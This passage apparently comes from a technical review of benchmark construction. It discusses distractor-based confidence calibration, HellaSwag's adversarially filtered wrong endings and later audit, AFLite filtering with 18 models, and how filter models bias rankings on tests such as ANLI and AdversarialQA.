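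*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) uses distractors differently. It builds them from templates, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer, and records whether the model changes its answer and how far its confidence moves. The larger these changes, the more it lowers the model's original confidence, using a curve fitted to 200 labeled examples for each task. DINCO needs no such examples. In tests with six models and seven benchmarks, CaliDist cut the average calibration error from 23% to 7%. It helped much less when GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stated their confidence as a percentage. The best variant lowered GPT-4o-mini's error only from 11.9% to 10.9%, and Gemini's from 12.7% to 12.3%.

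### What if the model knows too little to write good distractors?

Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that a distractor only has to be plausible to the model that wrote it, even if an expert might dismiss it at once, because the method measures that model's confidence. This is their reply to the concern that an ignorant model might write poor distractors, reject them all, and keep its high confidence in a wrong answer. They also found that the models rated their own distractors highly on average.

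GPT-4.1 answered a SimpleQA question about how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia with 17 years, at a confidence of 0.85. Its alternative answers, or distractors, ranged from two years to 22. The confidences added up to 6.19, and dividing by that total lowered the 0.85 to 0.14. One distractor, three years, was the true answer, and GPT-4.1 had rated it 0.90. This does no harm, because a distractor only has to contradict the main answer. Anyone who understands the question can suggest a number of years, so writing usable distractors takes much less knowledge than answering correctly.

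The reply works for a model that is unsure, but a firm misconception is harder to detect. Suppose a model gives 95% to Venus in the planet question from the first section, 5% to Mercury and nothing to the other planets. Its ratings add up to 1, so DINCO does not change the 95%, and self-consistency will not help if the model writes "Venus" every time. Ding's GPQA results suggest that misconceptions like this are common enough to matter. A model can therefore be poorly calibrated even when its ratings total about 1.

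A high total can also mislead. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it may come from inconsistent beliefs or from a measurement that fails to capture those beliefs, and proposes checking whether rewording changes the ratings. A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answers appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. DINCO presents both the main answer and the distractors as candidates in the prompt, which should keep this bias from favoring the main answer.

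### Distractors shown beside the true answer

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, showed models the true answer and the distractors together. Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives, and Chhikara tested whether language models do too. Nine models answered questions from three factual tests, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and FaVIQ, first without options and then with four. GPT-4o-mini, one of the nine, also wrote the three distractors for each question and judged the answers.

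Accuracy rose for every model on every test, and calibration error usually fell. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o went from 35% correct to 73%, and its calibration error fell from 0.450 to 0.037. GPT-4o-mini went from 8% correct to 47%, and its calibration error fell from 0.750 to 0.320. Calibration error rose slightly only for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo on TriviaQA, the easiest test, to 0.083 and 0.048.

These figures are weak evidence that considering alternatives made the models less confident. Providing four options that include the true answer makes a question much easier, and that alone reduces measured overconfidence. If GPT-4o was overconfident in every confidence band, its average stated confidence on SimpleQA was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or roughly 80% without options and 77% with them. By that estimate, its confidence hardly changed, and nearly all of the improvement came from answering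 more questions correctly.

### Diagnosing one model and ranking several

DINCO gives each model different distractors, meant to match that model's own weaknesses. This is legitimate because the method compares a model's ratings only with one another. The researchers then check the corrected confidence against answer keys that the model did not write. If the distractors left out the mistakes the model is most likely to make, the total of its ratings would be too low and the method would measure its overconfidence less accurately.

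The same match biases a ranking of models. If every model has to choose among options written by GPT-4o-mini, then GPT-4o-mini faces wrong answers that it probably rates as plausible, while the other models face wrong answers they didn't write. Chhikara's results are consistent with this bias. When the options were added, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to sixth of nine on SimpleQA, from third to fourth on FaVIQ and from fourth to fifth on TriviaQA. However, the study was not designed to test for this effect, and the models that overtook GPT-4o-mini may be better at recognizing an answer than at recalling one. Repeating the test with distractors from an unrelated model would help distinguish these explanations.

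Ranking models by their DINCO totals would not work either, because the totals depend on how the researcher collects the distractors and ratings. On the question about the mufti, GPT-4.1's total was 6.19 when the researchers used an approximation of beam search and "Yes" or "No" ratings, and 9.56 when they asked for a list of answers with a percentage for each. A gap that size between two models could therefore come from the procedure alone.

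A fair comparison of overconfidence requires giving every model the same questions, using answer keys that none of the models supplied, and not selecting questions based on which ones any model got wrong. Selecting questions that way can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. This also makes the calibration figures from Humanity's Last Exam harder to interpret, because it only included questions that leading models had failed.

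## HellaSwag: wrong endings written by one model and selected against another

HellaSwag is a commonsense test from 2019 in which a model reads the start of a short description and picks the most likely of four endings. OpenAI's first GPT model generated the wrong endings, Google's BERT was used to select which ones to keep, and both models were then tested on HellaSwag. It replaced SWAG, an earlier test of the same kind, on which BERT had come close to human scores within months of its release.

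### How BERT solved SWAG

One *SWAG* item begins with a woman sitting down at a piano on stage. In the right ending she nervously puts her fingers on the keys, and in one wrong ending she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. An LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of language model, wrote the wrong endings after training on books and video captions. Four simple classifiers then cut the candidates for each caption to nine, using the loop described in the first section. By the end, the classifiers could barely tell the real endings from the remaining machine-written ones. Crowd workers saw five of the nine next to the real ending, and the researchers dropped any machine-written ending that the workers ranked best or called gibberish.

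The best model that Zellers and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 59.2%, while five crowd workers voting together scored 88%. But a model given only the endings reached about 43%, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers warned that subtle patterns probably remained, because their classifiers had used only the style of the second sentence.

Later that year, *BERT* (2018) introduced the BERT model and reported that the larger of its two versions, BERT-Large, scored 86.3% on *SWAG*. That was slightly better than the one expert who had tried it, who scored 85%.

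Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested BERT-Large on altered versions of *SWAG* to find out how it had done so well. It scored 86.7% on the full items and 74.8% with the context removed. Scrambling the words of each ending but keeping the context lowered its score by less than 10 points. With both changes it scored 60.4%, still better than the best model of a few months earlier had scored on the intact test. BERT could therefore answer most of the questions from the words in the endings, without the context or the word order.

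Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2019) found much the same in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*. Their BERT scored 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it. They also read through the items and saw repeated words and other signs of machine writing in the wrong endings. They still took the 10.9-point difference as evidence that BERT made some use of the context.

A stronger filter than the original *SWAG* classifiers would not have been enough to remove these patterns, because *SWAG* also needed a better model to write the endings. Zellers and colleagues tested this by rerunning the filtering loop on endings from *SWAG*'s LSTM generator, with BERT-Large as the filter. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many endings they replaced. (This is a separate measurement from the 74.8% above, which came from the published test with the context removed.) When they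 used endings written by GPT, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. A filter can only choose among the endings it is given, and the LSTM's endings were all so unlike human writing that replacing one with another made little difference.

### Building HellaSwag

Zellers and colleagues kept some of the video captions from *SWAG*, those from a collection called ActivityNet, and added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. The real ending was the text that actually came next. They made the wrong endings as follows:

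1. They trained GPT further on each source and had it write many endings for each context. GPT sampled its words at random according to their probabilities. The researchers avoided beam search because it would have favored common words.
2. They gave each ActivityNet context nine of these endings to start with, and each WikiHow context five.
3. They ran the *SWAG* filtering loop on these endings, with BERT-Large in place of the simple classifiers. In each round, a fresh copy of BERT-Large trained on 80% of the items to pick the real ending out of four. In the other 20%, the researchers replaced wrong endings that it recognized easily with others from GPT's supply. They continued until its accuracy stopped falling, and skipped the replacements in any round in which BERT failed to learn anything.
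4. Crowd workers then saw the real ending with five of the surviving wrong ones. After each round, the researchers kept the three wrong endings that workers found least convincing and brought in two new ones.

The final test has 70,000 items, 25,000 from ActivityNet and 45,000 from WikiHow, chosen because workers were most likely to get them right.

Longer endings made the questions easier for both BERT and people. On WikiHow, BERT's accuracy was 70–90% before filtering. Filtering lowered it to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, since a longer text gives a classifier more to go on. The ActivityNet endings averaged only 13 tokens (words or pieces of words). Before the crowd workers' corrections, BERT scored 25.5% on them, which is about chance, but people scored only 60%, because the filter had kept whatever fooled BERT, including many reasonable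 endings. The two-sentence WikiHow endings averaged 41 tokens, which gave GPT about three times as much room to write something absurd. People scored 93.5% on these and BERT 41.1%.

Zellers and colleagues called this the "Goldilocks zone", where text is long enough for people to notice that it makes no sense but short enough that BERT often misclassifies it. For WikiHow, they settled on endings of two sentences. One wrong WikiHow ending advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. It is on topic and reads smoothly, but anybody who drives knows it is wrong.

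On ActivityNet, replacing realistic wrong endings over several rounds raised human accuracy from 60% to 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, eventually reaching 51.7% on the ActivityNet part of the test. Longer training probably caused some of this increase, but the human corrections also undid some of the filtering.

### The scores, and why they do not show a family effect

These are the test scores in percent, with each model's earlier *SWAG* score for comparison:

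| | Part in building HellaSwag | SWAG | HellaSwag | ActivityNet items | WikiHow items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Removed plausible wrong endings | 88 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| BERT-Large | Filter model | 86.3 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 45.0 |
| GPT | Generator | 78.0 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| BERT-Base | Smaller version of the filter model | 81.6 (validation set) | 40.5 | 45.7 | 37.7 |
| ESIM+ELMo | None | 59.2 | 33.3 | 36.6 | 31.5 |

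BERT-Large, the filter model, scored highest on HellaSwag, which surprised Zellers and colleagues. Being the filter may still have lowered its score. BERT-Large was the strongest model to begin with, and nobody knows how far ahead it would have been on unfiltered endings. SWAG is a poor substitute for that comparison, because the result depends on how the lead is measured. BERT-Large's lead over GPT shrank from 8.3 points on SWAG to 5.6 on HellaSwag, but grew slightly as a ratio, from 1.11 times GPT's score to 1.13 times. GPT may also have been at a disadvantage, since it had written the wrong endings.

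The filter also made the test harder for models it didn't use. ESIM+ELMo, the best model in the original *SWAG* study, scored 26 points lower on HellaSwag than on SWAG. A weaker model that relies on the same clues as BERT can therefore still score below BERT, even though the builders selected the wrong endings to fool BERT.

GPT and BERT-Base are the same size and, according to *BERT*, almost identical in design, except that GPT reads only from left to right and BERT reads in both directions. BERT-Base scored 3.6 points higher than GPT on *SWAG* but 1.2 points lower on HellaSwag. That is what one would expect if using BERT-Large to filter the endings hurt BERT-Base more than using GPT to write them hurt GPT.

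On ActivityNet, which both tests use, BERT-Base was still 1.9 points ahead of GPT. It fell behind only on WikiHow, which *SWAG* does not contain, so the new material could account for the whole reversal. GPT wrote the wrong endings for both sources and BERT-Large filtered both, so if these roles had decided whether BERT-Base or GPT scored higher, the same model should have led on both. If anything, the filtering should have lowered BERT-Base's score more on ActivityNet, where it had reduced BERT-Large to chance, although the crowd workers' replacements may have hidden this effect.

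Zellers and colleagues suggested that processing text from left to right might suit WikiHow, and that long passages might be too difficult for a small model that processes text in both directions. They did not test these explanations. It is also unclear how writing the wrong endings should affect GPT's score. It could lower the score if GPT rates them especially highly, or raise it if GPT learns during training to recognize them. To isolate a family effect, a researcher would have to filter the same pool of items with different models and compare the results, as Phang and colleagues later did with existing questions.

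Some evidence also suggests that the models were learning the test rather than common sense in general. BERT-Large scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag after training on SWAG. Even after training on HellaSwag itself, it scored about five points lower on activities and how-to topics absent from the training items.

### What happened with a weaker filter

Zellers and colleagues wanted to know how difficult HellaSwag would be for future models. They could not test those models, so they made the filter weaker instead. They filtered the WikiHow items separately with five different systems, left out the human corrections, and tested BERT-Large on each version.

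BERT-Large scored 63% when BERT-Base was the filter and about 41% when it was its own filter. Filtering with the simple classifiers from *SWAG* hardly lowered its score. Zellers and colleagues concluded that a model stronger than the filter does better, but not well enough to solve the task.

The gap of about 22 points is the closest the study comes to measuring how much a model's score falls when that model is also the filter. But the gap mixes two effects. BERT-Large was the model taking the test, but it was also a better detector than BERT-Base, with about three times as many parameters, so it would probably have left harder endings for every model. Separating the two effects would require another filter as strong as BERT-Large but from a different family, and the five filters included none. The experiment does show that a builder can't rely on a small model to keep a test hard for a larger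 model from the same family.

### A forecast of 100,000 years

Zellers and colleagues also estimated how much computing it would take to reach human accuracy. They plotted the models' HellaSwag scores against the time each would have taken to pretrain on a single modern graphics card, fitted a line and extended it to the human score. The line reached that score at a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. They called this a rough estimate and said it assumed no improvements in algorithms or hardware.

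The official HellaSwag leaderboard (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) lists BERT-Large at 47.3% on May 19, 2019, and Facebook's RoBERTa at 85.2% on July 25. RoBERTa is BERT with a better training recipe, so a close relative of the filter model had closed most of the gap to people's 95.6% in just over two months. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3% with ten solved examples in its prompt.

The line had been fitted to a handful of early models and accounted only for changes in computing power. The weaker-filter experiment was misleading in a similar way, because it compared BERT-Large with a smaller model trained by the same method and so could not show what a better method would do.

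The newer models also did worse on a different part of the test. BERT-Large, GPT and BERT-Base had all scored lower on WikiHow than on ActivityNet, but RoBERTa scored 90.9% on WikiHow and 74.6% on ActivityNet, and GPT-4 scored 98.0% and 90.1%. GPT-4 also beat the human score on WikiHow, which was 96.5%. WikiHow's longer endings had made mistakes easier for people to see, and they now seemed to do the same for models, so the Goldilocks zone had depended on BERT as much as on the text.

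Zellers and colleagues had expected the test to be solved eventually, and planned to build another in the same format with the best generator and filter available at the time. Many developers kept using HellaSwag instead. It was part of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, where thousands of people compared models, and most of them tested on the public validation set because the answers to the official test set were never released.

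### The 2025 audit

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, checked all 10,042 items in that validation set. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the labeling, and the researchers told it which ending was supposed to be correct. Edwin Chen had estimated in 2023, from a sample of 300 items, that 36% contained errors. Claude found many more:

| Problem | All items | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
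|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Ungrammatical right ending | 6.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| At least one ungrammatical wrong ending | 39.4% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| Nonsensical right ending | 1.5% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| At least one nonsensical wrong ending | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Another ending just as good as the right one | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude disagreed with the key | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

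The ActivityNet contexts are video captions, and GPT wrote only the wrong endings, so Chizhov and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they attribute the ungrammatical contexts to GPT.

The difference between right and wrong endings matters more, because a model can use it to find the answer. Each item has three wrong endings and one right one, so the figures in the table exaggerate the difference somewhat. If nonsense occurred independently in each wrong ending, a rate of 84.5% per item would mean that about 46% of wrong endings were nonsense, compared with 1.5% of right ones. For bad grammar, the figures are about 15% and 6%. Claude may have widened these gaps when labeling the endings, since it knew which one was meant to be right.

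Some of this nonsense was intentional, because the wrong endings were meant to seem ridiculous to people. Chizhov and colleagues argue that a wrong ending should make sense on its own and be wrong only given the context. Otherwise a model can reject it without reading the context.

The labels for nonsense are also less reliable than those for grammar. For a later version of the paper, the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the labeler and had two people label 100 of the items. The two people agreed on whether the context had a grammatical error for 78% of these items, but agreed on whether any wrong ending was nonsensical for only 40%. Their lists of other endings that fitted equally well had almost nothing in common. The 21.1% in the table is therefore uncertain. The people and Gemini mostly agreed on which ending was best.

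The defects seem to affect scores. In the later version, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B scored 62% on the whole set, 65% on items with a grammatical error in a wrong ending, and 52% on items with one in the right ending. Balepur and colleagues used a tool to check HellaSwag against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. The tool flagged every item for breaking more than one rule, so it is not much help in finding the worst items.

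### Answering without the context

Chizhov and colleagues then removed the contexts, leaving only the endings and, for ActivityNet, the first words of the sentence that each ending completes. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. This is not an accuracy score, because it includes answers that were wrong both times. DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, for example, gave the same answer on 65% of all items, including the same wrong answer on 39% of all items. The unchanged wrong answers suggest that the models had not simply memorized the test.

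In the paper's breakdown of these answers, the eight small models, with one to two billion parameters, got between about 32% and 52% right without the context. Two larger models, each with 32 billion, did better. When Qwen 2.5 saw all four endings and chose one by number, it scored about 70% without the context and 92% with it. In the same setting, OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored about 50% without the context and 86% with it. When the researchers instead took the ending to which OLMo 2 assigned the highest average probability, its scores were 65% and 87%, so the result depends partly on how the model is asked. None of these models had trained on the task in the way BERT had for *SWAG*, so their scores are not directly comparable with BERT's 74.8%.

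All ten models answered the same 18% of the items correctly without the context. Ten models guessing at random would all be right on about one item in a million, so these endings clearly contain strong clues. The audit also reports that at least one model was right on 75% of the items, but that figure means little because random guessing by ten models would produce 94%.

Other multiple-choice tests depend much more on the question. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, sampled 1,000 items from each of four tests and replaced every word of the question with a placeholder. These are the average scores of three open models with seven to nine billion parameters:

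| Test | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| ARC (school science) | 91.4% | 40.5% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 83.4% | 26.7% |

By this measure, HellaSwag's options gave away the right answer more than those of the other three. It was also the only one of the four whose wrong answers came from a language model and a filter of this kind. The filter used BERT-Large to detect endings that were recognizably wrong, and later models could detect clues that it had missed.

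Chizhov and colleagues released GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of the test with 1,525 of the 10,042 items. They removed items for most of the defects above, and items whose endings differed too much in length, because models tended to prefer longer endings. They also removed any item that at least seven of their ten models answered correctly without the context. The larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on the original test, and the smaller models scored lower. Without the context, the smaller models scored below chance on GoldenSwag.

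The selection would have produced some of that last result even if the clues remained. The researchers discarded items that these models had guessed correctly, then tested the same models on what was left. A better test of GoldenSwag would use models that had no part in choosing its items.

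## Eighteen models take turns as the filter

To test whether a filter is unfair to the model it uses, researchers can filter the same questions with many models and compare the results. Phang and colleagues did this in 2021 with 18 models and four existing datasets. Strong filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Almost every model also fell in the rankings when it was the filter, and none rose. HellaSwag lacked this comparison, and BERT-Large ranked first on it despite being the filter.

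### How AFLite chooses items

The researchers used a method called AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it to build a large commonsense test, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, worked out the theory and tried it on more datasets. Unlike the loop used for SWAG and HellaSwag, AFLite needs no spare wrong endings and trains the large model only once. It works like this:

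1. Train the filter model briefly on a small part of the data, then set that part aside.
2. Run every other item through the model and save its *representation*, the list of numbers the model computes just before it produces an answer.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to predict the right answers from the representations of a random portion of the items, and have it predict the answers to the rest. Do this many times with different random portions.
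4. Give each item a *predictability score*, the share of these classifiers that got it right. Only classifiers that had not trained on the item count.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, as long as they reach a set threshold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the remaining items until few of them reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a minimum size.

A linear classifier does little more than add up the numbers with different weights, so if most of the classifiers get an item right, its answer was easy to read off the filter model's representation. That may be because the item contains a giveaway, such as the word "not" in a contradiction, or because the item is easy. AFLite has no way to separate the two cases.

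Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, the natural language inference dataset in which Gururangan and colleagues had found such giveaways. They used three filters of increasing strength, then trained and tested models on each filtered version. These are the scores in percent:

| | Unfiltered | ESIM as filter | BERT as filter | RoBERTa as filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
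| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |

RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points on the unfiltered data, by 9.6 points when BERT was the filter, but by only 5.6 when RoBERTa was. This is consistent with filtering penalizing the model used as the filter, although RoBERTa still came first on the version it had filtered. Three models so different in strength are too few to show much about rankings. Human accuracy also fell by about 10 points under the strongest filter, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged that AFLite might remove items that are easy for good reasons.

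### Changing only the test

Filtering in that study changed the training data as well as the test, but Phang and colleagues wanted to change only the test. They ran AFLite on the training items as usual, training 64 classifiers per round, and also used those classifiers to score the test items. In each round they removed every test item that at least 48 of the classifiers (75%) got right. They never trained a classifier on the test items. Most filters removed more than half of the test items in the first round.

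The 18 models came from families including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA, BART and DeBERTa. Each one served as a filter and was tested on the versions filtered by each of the 18, which makes 324 pairings for each dataset. The researchers averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs with different random seeds.

Each filter model had trained on only a tenth of the training items for the two inference datasets, and on 5,000 items for the other two. A separate copy, trained on the full training set, took the tests. Even when the filter and the tested model had the same name, they shared only a base model, so any penalty in this experiment is one that carries over between separately trained copies.

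| Dataset | Task | Unfiltered scores, weakest to strongest model | Scores under the strongest filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Natural language inference, many genres | 60.2–90.8% | About 35–45% |
| SNLI | Natural language inference, photo captions | 73.4–93.1% | About 35–45% |
| Cosmos QA | Commonsense questions about short texts | 41.6–87.6% | Mostly well above chance |
| SocialIQA | Commonsense questions about social situations | 42.4–81.2% | Mostly well above chance |

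Filtering with a stronger model left a harder test. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, but after filtering with the strongest model, the large version of Microsoft's DeBERTaV3, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA changed less, perhaps because the models already found them harder and the classifiers could remove fewer items.

The very weakest models were an exception, doing slightly better on three of the four datasets as the filters got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak filter would then keep the items on which those rules fail, and other weak models would fail on them too. A strong filter would get such items right and remove them.

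### Filtered by its own base model

The researchers measured the penalty by ranking the 18 models on each unfiltered test, then again on the version filtered by each model's own base model. Nearly all the models fell, typically by several places, whereas a model's rank should have stayed about the same if the filter had no special effect on it. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom.

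A strong filter makes a test harder for every model, but comparing ranks removes that effect. All 18 models took the same filtered test, and the model used as the filter fell in rank.

The ranks do not show how large the penalty is in percentage points. When 18 models score between 35% and 45%, adjacent models are about 0.6 points apart on average, so a fall of several places could mean a loss of only two or three points.

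### Distorted rankings or noise?

The models' ranking also changed from filter to filter when the filter was an unrelated model. Phang and colleagues suggest this could be because filtering favors models whose mistakes differ from the filter's, or because it leaves so many difficult items that the models are mostly guessing and their ranking is largely random.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, had already warned of the first problem. They noted that a developer could even exploit it, for example by not training a new model on the filter model's training text, so that the two models make different mistakes. They added that if the filter model has mastered a skill, filtering can remove that skill from the test entirely, even though the task still requires it.

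The second explanation is plausible for MNLI and SNLI. If 1,000 items survived filtering, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, more than twice the average gap between neighboring models. Comparing models on the same items reduces this uncertainty somewhat, but averaging over training runs does not remove it, because every run uses the same limited set of questions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a similar problem in a comparison of 21 models used as judges. On one benchmark, all 21 scored within 13.5 points of one another, and tiny differences produced large changes in rank.

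Filtering can also leave a ranking almost unchanged if the models' scores stay far apart. *MMGist* (2026) cut a collection of 23,250 test items for models that handle both images and text to 7,262, removing many that models could answer with little use of the image or that had become too easy. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the gap between the top five and the bottom five grew from 26.9 points to 32.3. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.98, and the top three models stayed the same. *MMGist* used a different kind of filtering from AFLite, so its results do not rule out distortion in the earlier study.

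Random guessing cannot explain everything that Phang and colleagues found. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed well above chance and the stronger ones tended to rank higher, but the exact order still depended on the filter. Noise would also move models both up and down. A model that starts in 14th place has more room to rise than to fall, yet no model rose when its own base model was the filter. Most likely, noise caused much of the reshuffling on MNLI and SNLI, and the penalty for the filter's own model is a real distortion.

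Samuel Bowman, who worked on both papers, drew a harsher conclusion in a talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*. He used the term "ranking artifacts" for predictable patterns in rankings that do not come from ability. In his view, a test made up of one model's failures cannot fairly compare models, and its absolute scores are meaningless. If a researcher collected only questions that a particular person had got wrong, that person would score 0% however capable they were. He still thought such questions were useful for training models and studying their weaknesses. The paper is more cautious and does not rule out filtered tests. The 2022 abstract by Phang and colleagues advises researchers to "tread carefully".

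A builder can at least check how much of a ranking is noise. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) calculates confidence intervals for ranks, so a model might be placed "between third and eighth" instead of fifth. In its data, scores in 27 of 57 exam subjects barely separated 15 models. The same calculation on a filtered test would show which changes in rank are too large to be luck.

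### Items that people disagree about

Five people labeled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and the dataset builders kept an item only if at least three of them agreed, so average agreement cannot be lower than 60%. On the full MNLI test set, it was 88.5%. It was 87.2% among the items left by the weakest filter and 73.2% among those left by DeBERTaV3-Large. On SNLI, agreement similarly fell from 88.1% to 73.2% under the strongest filter.

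People disagreed much less about the labels of items removed in the first round. On MNLI, they agreed on about 91% of these labels whichever model was the filter. Stronger filters seem to have removed the clear items and left more of the disputed ones. The number of items kept did not depend consistently on the filter's strength on these two datasets, so stronger filters keeping fewer items cannot alone explain the fall in agreement.

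Some of these disputes have no right answer. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some regulators have said yes. A model can lose a point here for choosing the less popular of two reasonable answers. A test made up largely of such items ranks models by how well they predict the majority's view.

Newer models make this problem worse. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) read 40 of the MNLI items that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got "wrong", and all of them left some room for interpretation. For one item, 31 of 100 people had given the same answer as the model. Filtering MNLI with a model this strong might therefore leave almost nothing but disputed items.

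Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these items and asking models to predict how people's answers will split, instead of marking a single answer as correct. They also suggest using several models together as the filter. That might spread the penalty among them, but it would not solve the problem of disputed items, because all but the very weakest of the 18 filters clearly favored such items.

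### When people write items to fool a model

Some builders instead have people write new questions that a model must get wrong. The writers see the model's answers and can look for its weak points.

Nie, Williams and colleagues built ANLI, a natural language inference test, in this way (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019). They gave paid online workers a passage and a label, and asked them to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would get wrong. The workers saw the model's probability for each label, and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. When the model got a statement wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

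One passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The intended label was contradiction, but the model classified the statement as following from the passage. One of the three checkers also disagreed with the intended label and chose "neither". Bowman warned that writers who can see the model's answer may settle close calls against it without meaning to. However, an expert who reviewed 500 items from each round found only 3–4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

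BERT-Large was the filter in the first round, and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. For the RoBERTa rounds, the researchers trained several copies with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. For each new round, they also added the earlier rounds' items to the training data. Workers fooled the model with a confirmed item in about 18% of attempts in the first round and 8–9% in the later ones.

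BERT scored 0% on the first round's test, as the procedure guarantees. RoBERTa scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the two rounds it had filtered. It could score above zero because only one copy had to get each item wrong. Both scores were still below the 33% expected from random guessing, so the copies evidently shared many of their mistakes.

Nie and colleagues then trained three models on all the training data, including ANLI's own. The third, XLNet, had not been used to collect ANLI.

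| Test | Filter | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | None | 86.0% | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| ANLI, round 1 | BERT | 57.4% | 67.6% | 73.8% |
| ANLI, round 2 | RoBERTa | 48.3% | 50.7% | 48.9% |
| ANLI, round 3 | RoBERTa | 43.5% | 48.3% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa was 16.4 points ahead of BERT on the round that BERT filtered, but less than a point ahead on the two rounds that RoBERTa filtered, where it also fell behind XLNet. The later rounds differed in other ways, including the source of the passages in round 3, but the change came when RoBERTa became the filter. Training on thousands of items that had fooled RoBERTa did not remove this disadvantage.

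Phang and colleagues retested ANLI with their own models, trained only on SNLI and MNLI. On the second and third rounds, most models scored near chance and the largest DeBERTa models did better, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. A model that scores below chance tends to pick particular wrong answers rather than guess, and RoBERTa-Large did this even though its training differed from that of the RoBERTa copies that had filtered the items.

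This can mislead researchers years later. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) presents a small system that works from graphs and never reads the original text. After training on ANLI, it scored 48.0% on the second round and 44.9% on the third, and the paper describes it as competitive with strong text models on these two rounds, the hardest. Those models include RoBERTa-Large, which has published scores of 48.9% and 44.4%. On the first round, which BERT had filtered, RoBERTa was 16 points ahead. The new system probably matches RoBERTa on the later rounds at least partly because RoBERTa was used to build them. BERT is a safer comparison for those two rounds, where it and the new system scored about the same.

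### AdversarialQA and the luck of one training run

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method to build a reading comprehension test known as AdversarialQA. A worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer in the text. The model then answered the question. If the two answers overlapped by more than 40% on a measure of shared words, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker had to try again.

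The researchers collected three sets of questions, one each against BiDAF (an older, weaker model), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. They dropped any validation or test question for which none of three other people matched the writer's answer. Stronger filters again produced questions that were harder for people too. The average word overlap between human answers and the reference answers was 78.5% on BiDAF's test set and 73.7% on RoBERTa's.

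Bartolo and colleagues also measured how much the filter's effect depended on chance. They retrained each filter model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original models had given no exactly correct answers on their own sets. After retraining, BiDAF got 11.6% exactly right, BERT 18.9% and RoBERTa 16.1%. The difficulty of some questions had therefore depended on a weakness specific to one training run. All three retrained models still did far worse than people, who gave exactly the reference answer about 60% of the time.

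After training on all the collected data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 3.0 points on BERT's set, and BERT beat RoBERTa by 1.4 points on RoBERTa's. These results seem to show the same penalty as in ANLI, but the evidence is weaker because BERT also led by 1.3 points on ordinary questions not written to fool a model.

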